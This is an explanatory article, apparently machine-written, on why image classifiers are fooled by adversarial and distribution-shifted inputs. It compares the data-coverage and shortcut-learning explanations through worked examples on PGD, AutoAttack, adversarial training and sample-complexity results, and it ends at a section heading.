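# Why Image Classifiers Are Fooled: Gaps in the Training Data or Learned Shortcuts Such as Colour

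## Image classifiers and the ways they are fooled

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as cat, truck or ship. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from a large collection of labelled pictures instead of following rules written by a programmer. The best of them make very few errors on ordinary test pictures, but a change that leaves the object plain to any human viewer can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Researchers have offered two main explanations. The coverage explanation is that the training pictures are at fault, because they may be too few, unrepresentative or full of fragile patterns. Under the shortcut explanation, the fault is in the network, which may learn to rely on an easy cue such as colour and never need the object's shape. Judging between them requires knowing how a classifier reaches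 an answer and how an attacker can change it.

### From pixels to class scores

A computer stores a colour picture as a grid of pixels, each with three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for its red, green and blue brightness. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels, or 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. ImageNet, the other standard set, has about 1.2 million larger training photographs in 1,000 classes.

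The simplest classifier multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. It has one set of weights for each class, and the class with the highest score wins. The lecture slides in Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025) use a toy picture of four pixels with brightness 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, and the constant is 3.2, so the dog score is

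1.5 × 56 + 1.3 × 231 + 2.1 × 24 + 0 × 2 + 3.2 = 437.9.

The weights for the other two classes give −96.8 for "cat" and 60.75 for "ship", so the answer is "dog". A neural network stacks many layers of such weighted sums, with a simple non-linear operation between layers, often replacing negative values with zero.

The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. In an example from Stanford CS231n, a picture of a cat gets scores of 3.2 for cat, 5.1 for car and −1.7 for frog. The resulting probabilities are 0.13, 0.87 and almost zero. The loss measures how wrong the answer is. It is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, which here is −log 0.13 = 2.04. The loss would be zero if the probability of cat were 1.

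Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them to lower the average loss over the labelled pictures. For each small batch of pictures, the training program calculates the gradient, meaning how fast the loss would rise or fall with each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure doesn't specify which visual property the network should rely on, so the network can use any property that lowers the loss.

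### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a classifier errs while a human still sees the original class. The name dates from 2013, but spammers had already been evading learned filters for years by adding innocent words to their messages. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that changes people could hardly see could fool highly accurate image networks. They searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. They altered randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet, a leading ImageNet network of the day, had classified correctly, and the network then labelled them all "ostrich".

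Random noise fools classifiers far less effectively than calculated changes do. On handwritten digits, with brightness running from 0 to 1, Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits barely readable, and accuracy was still 51%. Calculated changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. Many of the pictures altered by calculation also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different pictures.

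To compare results, researchers fix a perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make. The usual rule limits the change to each brightness value separately, while another common rule limits the combined size of all the changes. Under the usual rule, the budget for CIFAR-10 is normally 8/255 of the brightness range, so a value of 200 may become anything from 192 to 208. For ImageNet it is often 4/255. The budget is an imperfect stand-in for "a human still sees the original class". In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 pictures that had fooled a strongly defended network at 8/255. From this small study they estimated that the original label no longer fits about 10% of attacked pictures. Such pictures are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, though they count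 as errors in benchmarks.

An attack, then, is a search for the change that raises the loss most within the budget:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here *x* is the picture, *y* its true class, *θ* the network's weights, *L* the loss and *δ* the change to the picture. The condition under "max" keeps every entry of *δ* between −*ε* and *ε*, where *ε* is the budget. In their MIT lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Belyaeva, Chung and Finalyson (2018) present the attack as the reverse of training. It adjusts the picture to raise the loss while the weights stay fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on a fixed set of pictures.

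Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a fast way to do this in a single step: find out for each brightness value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss, and move it by the whole budget in the harmful direction. The projected gradient attack, today's standard method, takes many smaller steps and checks the direction afresh each time:

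$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L),\; x^{0}-\varepsilon,\; x^{0}+\varepsilon\big)$$

Here *α* is the step size, ∇ₓ*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, and "clip" keeps every value within the budget around the original picture *x*⁰.

An attack on three brightness values of 120, 64 and 200 has a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. It starts from a random point within the budget, say 127, 60 and 199, where the gradient is 0.03, −0.40 and 0.11. The attack uses only the signs of the gradient, so it raises the first and third values by 2 and lowers the second by 2, which gives 129, 58 and 201. The first value is now 9 above its original, which exceeds the budget, so the attack clips it to 128. To a first approximation, the step has raised the loss by 0.03 × 1 + 0.40 × 2 + 0.11 × 2 = 1.05. The next step uses the gradient at the new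 point, 128, 58 and 201.

Changes this small can alter a classifier's answer because there are so many of them. In the four-pixel example, "dog" leads "ship" by about 377 points. The dog and ship weights differ by 1.5, 1.05, 1.9 and 0.3, so an attacker with a budget of 8 can cut the lead by at most 8 × 4.75 = 38 points, which is too little to change the answer. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values an attacker can change. Belyaeva and colleagues show that when a classifier is a plain weighted sum, the largest possible shift in a score is the budget multiplied by the sum of the weights' absolute values, which can be large even when each weight is small.

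### AutoAttack

A network may withstand an attack only because the attack is weak. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes how the projected gradient attack can fail because of its fixed step size, which suits some networks and not others, or because of its loss function. When a network gives the true class a probability of almost exactly 1, the computer rounds the gradient of the loss to zero, and the attack can't use it to choose a direction. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant causes this problem without changing how the network classifies any image. Croce and Hein found that the gradient was zero almost everywhere for one published CIFAR-10 defence. When they divided the scores by a constant, the previously ineffective attack began to work.

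Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of the projected gradient attack that choose their own step sizes and differ in the loss they maximise. The third looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier put the picture in another class. The fourth, Square Attack, tests altered pictures on the classifier without using gradients, so a defence cannot stop it by hiding the gradient. A picture counts as withstanding AutoAttack only if all four attacks fail.

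The usual measure of robustness is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) recounts that AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the inventors had reported for all but one of 49 defences, and that the difference was more than 30 percentage points for eight of them. AutoAttack is now the standard test on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust classifiers, which also accepts results from attacks that researchers tailor to a particular defence. Robustness figures based on a single weak attack, particularly an older one, are suspect.

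### Adversarial training and two ways of counting

Ordinary training minimises the loss on typical pictures and makes no allowance for an adversary. Adversarial training does. It means training on images attacked afresh at each step and labelled with their true class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

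$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attack described earlier. The outer part chooses the weights that minimise the average loss under that attack (𝔼 stands for the average over pictures and labels). The program takes a batch of pictures, attacks each one using the network's current weights, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions. It has to compute new attacks each time because the network keeps changing. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step attack makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation. Even so, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still describes adversarial training as the dominant defence.

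Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using seven-step attacks with a budget of 8/255. It classified 87.3% of the 10,000 unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Under a 20-step projected gradient attack, it classified 45.8% correctly, which is its robust accuracy.

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that an attack turns into errors, so its denominator excludes images the network already got wrong. Here it is (8,730 − 4,580) / 8,730 = 47.5%, assuming the attack did not accidentally correct any existing errors. Subtracting the robust accuracy from 100% would give 54.2%, which overstates the attack's effect.

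Both figures depend on the attack and on its budget, the largest change it may make to any pixel. The same network kept 56.1% accuracy under the single-step attack and 50.0% under a seven-step one. Progress at a budget of 8/255 has been slow. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the adversarially trained networks on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 network classified 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack, so the attack succeeded on about 20% of the pictures the network had classified correctly. The best ordinary network reached 99.5% on unaltered pictures.

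### Four kinds of fooling

Researchers have studied imperceptible perturbations more than any other way of fooling image classifiers. These are small, calculated changes to an image, kept within a set size limit. They require an attacker, or at least an attack program, to search for the change within that limit that most misleads the classifier.

An attacker can also change a picture's hue and saturation while leaving its outlines and light-dark contrasts largely alone. Turning a red car green far exceeds a budget of 8/255, since some pixel values may change by 200/255, but anyone can see that it is still a car.

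In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) covered photographs with visible masks of semi-transparent geometric shapes and asked six people to sort them into ten ImageNet classes. The participants averaged more than 93% correct even under the most opaque mask. Several of the neural networks tested often did much worse than the participants, starting with the faintest mask.

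Natural changes of style or background can fool a classifier without an attacker. The object may appear in a drawing when the training set had photographs, or in an unusual setting. Because nobody has searched for the most harmful picture, the error rate reflects pictures as they happen to occur, not the worst case. The attack success rate is also harder to measure here, because a drawing has no unaltered original. Zimmerli and colleagues estimated it by comparing accuracy on the changed pictures with accuracy on a similar set of ordinary ones. When they checked this method on attacks for which they did have the originals, its estimates were about 3 percentage points too low on average.

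The four kinds of fooling need not share one cause. A network could fail on shifted colours because it relies on colour, yet be vulnerable to imperceptible perturbations for some other reason. A remedy for one kind of fooling may also do nothing for another. Zimmerli and colleagues retrained three copies of ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet network, with masks over half of the training pictures. The networks became more robust to masks, including those with new shapes and arrangements, but the improvement did not carry over to masks in new colours.

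## What each explanation claims and what it predicts

The coverage explanation and the shortcut explanation each make several claims, and evidence for one claim often doesn't support another. A toy task with three colours and three shapes helps distinguish these claims.

### Three colours and three shapes

Suppose a classifier must sort pictures into circles, squares and triangles, and each shape can be red, green or blue. The nine combinations of shape and colour form the cells of a grid. The training set has 100 pictures each of red circles, green squares and blue triangles, and none from the other six cells.

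Two rules fit this training set perfectly. The shape rule names the shape. The colour rule answers "circle" for red, "square" for green and "triangle" for blue. Each gets all 300 training pictures right, and ordinary test pictures from the same three cells can't separate them either. They differ only on the other six cells, where the colour rule is always wrong:

| Colour rule's answer | Circle | Square | Triangle |
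|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | "circle", right (in training) | "circle", wrong | "circle", wrong |
| **Green** | "square", wrong | "square", right (in training) | "square", wrong |
| **Blue** | "triangle", wrong | "triangle", wrong | "triangle", right (in training) |

On a test with equal numbers from all nine cells, the shape rule scores 100% and the colour rule scores 1/3, no better than guessing. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, used this design and proved that if every cue has *L* possible values, a network that follows one cue perfectly scores 1/*L* on each of the others. The networks they trained on such pictures mostly followed colour.

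### The coverage explanation

One version of the coverage explanation is that the training pictures are too few or unrepresentative. In the toy task they are unrepresentative, because six cells are empty and nothing in training shows how to classify a red square. They would be too few if every cell had some pictures but not many.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, gave the claim about numbers its strongest form. They analysed an artificial task in which each example is a list of *d* numbers, scattered at random around one of two opposite centres. They set the scatter so that a single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% errors on unaltered data. To keep the error rate that low under attack, the number of examples *n* has to be much larger:

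$$\frac{c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \;\le\; n \;\le\; c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

Here *ε* is the perturbation budget, and *c* and *c′* are constants. The square root of *d* is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, so higher-resolution images require more data. The lower limit holds for every learning algorithm, so changing the network cannot remove it.

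The result depends on the kind of data, however, and photographs are not two random clouds. In a second artificial task, where every value was either −1 or +1, Schmidt and colleagues found that rounding each input value to the nearer of the two removed the need for extra examples. They concluded that a shortage of data explains the difficulty of robust training "at least partially".

The other version of the coverage explanation is that the pictures contain fragile patterns that predict the label. Suppose a certain set of pixels is on average 3 brightness steps lighter than some reference level in photographs of cats, and 3 steps darker than that level in photographs of dogs. No human would notice, but a network can add up the evidence over many pixels. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 steps can darken those pixels in a cat picture from +3 to −5, and the pattern then indicates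 "dog".

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made this precise for two classes, with the label *y* equal to +1 or −1. A feature *f* is any number calculated from the picture *x*. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after the attacker has chosen the worst permitted change *δ*:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

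A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. In the cat and dog example, the first average is 3 and the second is −5. Only the first condition matters in ordinary training, so a network can learn to rely on these features.

Unlike a gap in the training data, a non-robust feature can't be fixed by collecting more photographs, because it keeps predicting the label in new ones and training therefore still favours using it. This would also explain why the same attack can work on several networks, since networks trained separately on similar data are likely to pick up the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues supported the claim by training networks on pictures in which only such patterns matched the labels. They did not claim that non-robust features cause all adversarial examples.

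### The shortcut explanation

According to the shortcut explanation, the toy network fails because it follows the colour rule, even though the shape rule was equally available. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account, which sorts the rules a network might learn by where they work. Some rules fail even on the training pictures. Others work on those but fail on new pictures of the same kind, which is overfitting. A shortcut works on both and fails only when conditions change, while the intended rule continues to work.

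One demonstration used pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to the level of guessing when the objects could appear anywhere, because it had learned their location rather than their shape. The network was fully connected, with a separate weight for every pixel position. A convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position, could not have learned this shortcut from the same pictures.

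Geirhos and colleagues therefore traced shortcuts to two sources. The data must contain an opportunity for a shortcut, and something about the learner, such as the network's architecture, the loss function or the method of adjusting the weights, must make the unintended rule easier to learn. They argued that enlarging a dataset rarely removes these opportunities by itself, because many come from the world, where cows usually stand on grass.

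An earlier version of the idea concerned statistics that people don't consciously notice. In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) asked how networks could do so well on new photographs yet fail under tiny perturbations. They hypothesised that training and test photographs share superficial regularities, and that networks learn these instead of concepts such as "cat".

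Jo and Bengio tested this by changing the regularities while leaving the objects recognisable. Any picture can be broken down into waves of brightness, from broad gradients to fine detail. They made one version of CIFAR-10 without the finest detail and another without a random tenth of the waves. A 200-layer network trained on the original pictures misclassified 5.2% of the original test pictures and 23.4% of those without the finest detail. A network trained on the randomly filtered pictures misclassified 5.9% of randomly filtered pictures and 34.2% of those without the finest detail, a gap of 28 percentage points. Networks with 92 layers had similar gaps, so greater depth barely helped.

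Training on all three versions together cut the gap to about 2 points. Jo and Bengio thought the network had more likely learned a superficial tolerance for the filters than any concepts. But the coverage explanation predicts the same improvement, since the training set now included the missing kinds of picture. The experiment shows that the networks depended on the statistics of their training pictures, but not whether a better-chosen training set would have been enough.

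Supporters of the shortcut explanation disagree about how much of the fooling it accounts for. Geirhos and colleagues wrote that adversarial examples can "at least partly" be interpreted as a consequence of shortcut learning. Three of the same researchers dropped that qualification in *Shortcuts*, a popular version of the argument published in The Gradient. Some specialists in robustness to changed conditions also treat adversarial examples as one case of reliance on superficial correlations. They see an attack as a search for the worst change in conditions, and they think researchers should test many kinds of change instead of concentrating on tiny ones.

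This disagreement is partly about how to define a shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, found three definitions in use. A shortcut may be a feature that stops working when conditions change, a feature that does not cause the label, or a feature that a small attack can reverse. Under the last definition, every non-robust feature is a shortcut and the two explanations merge. They remain distinct under the first, which Geirhos and colleagues use, because the fragile pattern in the cat photographs would keep working in any ordinary photograph and only an attacker could reverse it.

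### Three meanings of "colour comes first"

A network's first layer computes weighted sums of red, green and blue values from neighbouring pixels, so the same sums can respond to both colours and edges. The network has no separate stage for colour, so the common summary of the shortcut explanation, that a network decides by colour before it gets to shape, is not literally true. Taylor and Xu (2021), in *Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks*, showed five networks 50 objects, each in 12 colours. The early layers represented colour and form almost independently. In later layers the two became increasingly entangled, so the pattern of responses to the 12 colours differed from object to object.

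The summary could still mean any of three things:

- Colour is learned earlier in training.
- Colour wins when the two cues disagree.
- Colour suffices, so shape is never learned.

The cue a network learns first does not always remain the most influential. Li and colleagues trained a network on coloured handwritten digits, with colour as the misleading cue. Colour influenced the network more at the start of training, but the digit's identity became dominant later.

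Pictures with conflicting cues can show which cue determines a classifier's decision. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) describes such a test with texture in place of colour. A small convolutional network had to name one of four shapes, each of which usually came with its own texture. It was right on 89.4% of pictures with matching cues and on only 5.6% of those with conflicting cues. It did worse than the 25% expected from random guessing because it followed the texture 87.9% of the time.

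The claim that colour suffices has a plausible mechanism. For the loss described earlier, the gradient with respect to the true class's score is *p* − 1, where *p* is the probability the network gives that class. A cat picture with *p* = 0.13 produces a gradient of −0.87. Once colour alone has raised *p* to 0.99, the gradient is −0.01, so the signal from which the network might have learned about shape is 87 times weaker. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) is named after this effect. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports an experiment in which all the training photographs of dogs were brightened and all those of cats were darkened. Results on unaltered photographs indicated that the network was classifying by brightness alone.

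But a network may contain information about shape that has little influence on its answers. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds on pictures in which every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land. On test pictures that included mismatched backgrounds, its accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94%, almost as accurate as a network trained on grey backgrounds. The first network had learned features for recognising the birds, but when the original backgrounds were present, they had more influence on its answers.

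That network may have acquired some of those features during its earlier training on ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues got similar results without such pretraining, including on coloured digits. The exception was a task that paired an easy cue, a handwritten 0 or 1 that matched the label perfectly, with a far harder one, a photograph of a car or truck. In that task they could not recover the harder cue well from inside the network. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that when colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, shape was still partly recoverable, though in some layers less so than before training. It is therefore too strong to say in general that a network relying on one cue never learned the other, and a network that decides by colour may need only a reweighting of what it has already learned.

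### A gap in the data and a preference in the learner

Adding 100 red squares, labelled "square", to the toy training set brings it to 400 pictures. The shape rule still gets them all right. The colour rule no longer fits the data, because it classifies the new squares as circles and gets only 300 of the 400 right, or 75%.

This doesn't force the network to use shape everywhere. The rule "go by colour, except for red squares" also fits all 400 pictures and scores only 4/9 on the full grid. The number of mismatched pictures also matters. With a single red square, the colour rule would be right on 300 of 301 pictures, and training could lower the average loss only slightly by abandoning it. In the standard version of the bird dataset, 240 of the 4,795 training pictures (about 5%) have a mismatched background. Kirichenko and colleagues found that accuracy on the hardest combination was 73.8%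 at that level and 91.9% when half the pictures were mismatched. *Complexity Matters* (2024) similarly reports that a misleading cue that closely matched the label kept its influence even after extended training, while a weakly matching one faded as the network learned the intended feature.

A shortcut therefore needs both a gap in the data and a network biased towards the shortcut feature. If the nine cells were equally full, colour would predict the label no better than chance, so even a network strongly biased towards colour would gain nothing from using it. If only the three matched cells were full but the network was biased towards shape, it would learn the shape rule and the gap would do no harm.

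The preference is not a fixed property of the network either. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* that networks trained on pictures with conflicting cues learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. In the four-shape experiment, randomising texture early in training raised the convolutional network's accuracy on conflicting pictures from 5.6% to 81.2%.

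### Why the training data cannot settle which cue is stable

In the toy task, a program cannot work out from the training pictures which cue will still predict the label when conditions change. Someone who wanted a colour classifier and called the classes 1, 2 and 3 would have collected the same 300 pictures with the same labels as someone who wanted a shape classifier. The colour rule is a mistake only because the second person wanted to classify by shape.

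Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that the problem remains when the cues sometimes disagree. Their example has two shapes, two colours and two labels, and the data come in equal parts from two sources. There are two ways the data might have arisen:

- **Shape is stable.** The label agrees with the shape 75% of the time in both sources. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other, or 85% overall.
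- **Colour is stable.** The label agrees with the colour 85% of the time in both sources. Shape agrees with the label 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other, or 75% overall.

Once the sources are mixed, both stories give the same data. Shape and colour both agree with the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of cases. Only shape agrees in 0.75 × 0.15 = 11.25%, only colour in 0.25 × 0.85 = 21.25%, and neither in the remaining 3.75%. Collecting more data from the same mixture therefore couldn't show which story is right. Lin and colleagues showed that a rival story of this kind exists under very general conditions.

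They then built both versions from coloured digits and tested them where the unstable cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Ordinary training gave 80.1% accuracy when colour was the stable cue and 14.5% when shape was. A method designed to find the stable cue without extra information scored 17.8% when that cue was colour and 67.2% when it was shape, because its built-in assumption suited only the shape version. A method that knew which source each picture came from did well in both, with 84.7% for colour and 66.4% for shape. Knowing the source helps because the stable cue's agreement with the label doesn't vary between sources.

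Extra information of this kind has to come from people, from records of how the pictures were collected, or from deliberate edits. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) studies edits that change a suspected shortcut, such as the background, but keep the label. Even these edits need care, because in the paper's simplified linear model, a single edit that accidentally alters the object but keeps the old label can reduce the weight on the intended feature to zero. Adding one correctly labelled training example in which the remaining shortcut does not match the label makes that weight positive again.

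### Where the predictions differ

The table sets out what each claim implies for five tests. The shortcut in question is colour.

| Test | Too few or unrepresentative pictures | Fragile patterns | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pictures of the same kind | Robust accuracy rises if numbers were the problem, but empty cells stay empty | Little change, since the new pictures contain the same patterns | Little change, since colour still predicts the label |
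| Pictures that break the link between colour and label | Fewer errors on unusual colours | Little change under imperceptible attacks | Fewer errors on unusual colours, if such pictures are common enough |
| A recoloured test picture | More errors, with no particular wrong answer favoured | No clear prediction, since the change far exceeds the budget | The wrong answer is the class that usually has the new colour |
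| An attack calculated on one network and tried on another | Can transfer | Transfers well between networks that learned the same patterns | Transfers between networks that rely on the same cue |
| Training for shape | Helps only if it adds missing kinds of picture | Little protection unless it also removes the fragile patterns | Fewer errors on recoloured pictures |

Recolouring pictures is the most informative of these tests, provided the experimenter records which wrong answers the network gives. A drop in accuracy alone could just mean that the training data contained no purple cars. But if the circles in the training data were red, and the network mislabels red squares as circles far more often than as triangles, it is relying on colour.

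Breaking the link between colour and label is a useful remedy, but it does little to show which explanation is right, because both predict an improvement. It can also make a network worse on some pictures, even when colour really was a shortcut. In Alavi's model, each cue has a strength, and the network answers correctly when the cues pointing to the true class outweigh the others. Suppose shape has strength 2, colour 1.5 and background 3. On a picture with the usual colour but a misleading background, the total is 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5, and the network answers correctly. After training has removed the influence of colour, the total is 2 − 3 = −1, and the network answers incorrectly.

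Transfer between networks is mainly evidence against a different idea, that fooling comes from a flaw in one trained network that retrained copies don't share. It doesn't help decide between the claims in the table. Even a shortage of data is compatible with transfer, since in the random-cloud task of Schmidt and colleagues, one fixed change per class is enough to defeat any classifier trained on too few examples.

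## Does more training data stop the fooling?

More training pictures make classifiers harder to fool, but each increase helps less than the one before, and nobody has stopped the fooling this way. The network at the top of the CIFAR-10 robustness leaderboard trained on 300 million computer-generated pictures as well as the real ones, yet attacks still fool it about a fifth of the time. The random-cloud task described earlier shows why robustness can require more examples than ordinary accuracy.

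### One example for accuracy, fifteen for robustness

In the random-cloud task of Schmidt and colleagues, each example *x* is a list of *d* numbers, and its class *y* is +1 or −1. Examples of class +1 scatter around a centre *θ*, and those of class −1 around the opposite point, −*θ*:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g$$

Here *g* is a list of independent random numbers from the standard bell curve, and *σ* sets the amount of scatter. Suppose *d* is 10,000, every entry of *θ* is either +1 or −1, and *σ* is 6. One entry is then very weak evidence of the class, because the noise is six times as large as the signal, but a classifier can add up the evidence from all 10,000 entries.

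A linear classifier gives each entry a weight and answers +1 if the weighted sum is positive. A natural way to choose the weights is to average the training examples, after reversing the signs of those from class −1. With *n* examples, this average equals *θ* plus leftover noise of about *σ*/√*n* in every entry. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no answers, so they can be rescaled until their squares add up to 1. On a new example, the score in favour of the true class then varies around some average *m* with a standard deviation of *σ*, and the classifier errs when the score falls below zero:

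$$\text{ordinary error} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right), \qquad m \approx \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/n}}$$

Φ(*z*) is the probability that a number drawn from the standard bell curve is below *z*. The leftover noise lowers *m* because it turns the weights away from the direction of *θ*.

With one training example, *m* is 100/√37 = 16.4, which is 2.7 standard deviations above zero, so the ordinary error is 0.3%. With *n* = 1 the ratio *m*/*σ* is roughly √*d*/*σ*², so one example is still enough in higher dimensions as long as *σ*² grows no faster than √*d*. Schmidt and colleagues set the scatter to meet this condition.

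Now let an attacker change every entry by up to *ε*. As for any weighted sum, the worst change lowers the score by *ε* times the sum of the weights' absolute values, written ‖*w*‖₁:

$$\text{robust error} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m-\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1}{\sigma}\right)$$

‖*w*‖₁ is about 80 here, and it can be at most √*d* = 100 when the squares of the weights add up to 1. An attack with *ε* = 0.5, half the size of the signal in each entry, lowers every score by about 40.

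| Training examples | Average score | Average score under attack | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4 | −23.5 | 0.3% | almost 100% |
| 7 | 40.3 | 0.3 | almost zero | 48% |
| 15 | 54.2 | 14.0 | almost zero | 1% |

The attack lowers the score by about 40 points in every row. More examples help because they bring the weights closer to the direction of *θ*, which raises the score the attacker has to overcome. *m* exceeds 40 only when *σ*²/*n* is below about 5.25, so the number of examples must grow in proportion to *σ*², and therefore to √*d*. If *d* rises from 10,000 to a million and *σ*² from 36 to 360, one example still gives an ordinary error of 0.3%, but the number needed to bring the robust error just below 50% rises from 7 to 69.

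Schmidt and colleagues needed a separate argument to cover every learning method, not just averaging. Suppose the entries of *θ* are drawn at random from a bell curve. A few noisy examples give little information about each entry, so the best estimate of it is close to zero. If all *d* estimates are smaller than *ε*, an attacker can subtract the estimated centre from examples of class +1 and add it to those of class −1. The two classes then look identical given the training examples, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The lower limit contains log *d* because the largest of *d* random entries grows slowly as *d* increases.

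This guarantee is weaker than the table may suggest. With the numbers above, the lower limit is less than one example, so it doesn't rule out a better method that needs only one. The limit requires many examples only when *d* is far larger.

### From random clouds to photographs

Schmidt and colleagues gave two reasons the result might not apply to real pictures. Pictures within a class may vary less, relative to the differences between classes, than the task assumes. A learning method that starts with suitable knowledge about pictures could also do well on photographs while failing for most other possible values of *θ*. Convolutional networks already have some of this knowledge built into their design.

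They therefore measured the effect on real data as well. They adversarially trained networks on random subsets of three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and SVHN (more than 600,000 photographed house-number digits). At each subset size they took the best result over several training budgets and network sizes, so that one badly chosen setting would not distort the comparison. Networks needed far more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it without an attack. On SVHN, accuracy without an attack levelled off as the training set grew, while accuracy under attack was still climbing.

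On CIFAR-10, their network classified nearly all of the attacked training pictures correctly but only 47% of the attacked test pictures. If the network had been too small, or the training procedure unable to cope with attacks, it would have failed on the training pictures too. Its resistance to attacks carried over only partly to new pictures, which is what a shortage of data would produce.

The amount of data needed also depended on the network. Digits in MNIST are almost pure black and white, so Schmidt and colleagues fixed the first layer to apply brightness thresholds, which undo most small changes. The network then needed far fewer training pictures, and it was nearly as robust as the best networks of the time against changes of up to 0.1 of the brightness range. The same layer made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10, where intermediate brightness values carry information.

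### Unlabelled and generated pictures

The random-cloud task suggests that the extra examples don't need labels. In the worked version, the classifier names the class correctly 99.7% of the time after one labelled example. Its answers can therefore serve as labels for the next 14 examples, and averaging all 15 gives nearly the same weights as true labels would.

Researchers have added both unlabelled photographs and generated pictures to the CIFAR-10 training data. In an older copy of the RobustBench table, included in Carlini's *Initial Query*, the 2019 entry *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* has a robust accuracy of 59.53% under AutoAttack, and a 2022 entry that used 10 million generated pictures has 60.27%. The record rose to 70.69% in 2023 with 50 million generated pictures and a larger network. For comparison, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss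 Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% for a small network, ResNet-18, with a low-compute form of adversarial training and no added pictures.

These figures do not isolate the effect of the pictures, because the networks and training methods differ too. One entry in the older table used 100 million generated pictures and reached 58.50%, less than the entry with 10 million.

Given the theory, it is odd that generated pictures help. The leaderboard does not count them as extra data, because the generators learned from CIFAR-10's own training photographs. In the random-cloud task, such pictures would be useless. A generator fitted to seven examples would scatter its output around their average, and averaging a million generated examples would only recover that same average.

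Generated pictures help on CIFAR-10, which means that the 50,000 photographs held more information about robust classification than adversarial training had been extracting. A generator has built-in assumptions about how pictures vary, and its new examples pass them on to the classifier. These assumptions resemble the prior knowledge that Schmidt and colleagues saw as a way round their result. The improvement also counts against the simplest version of the coverage explanation, in which the only solution is to collect more photographs.

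### A scaling law for adversarial training

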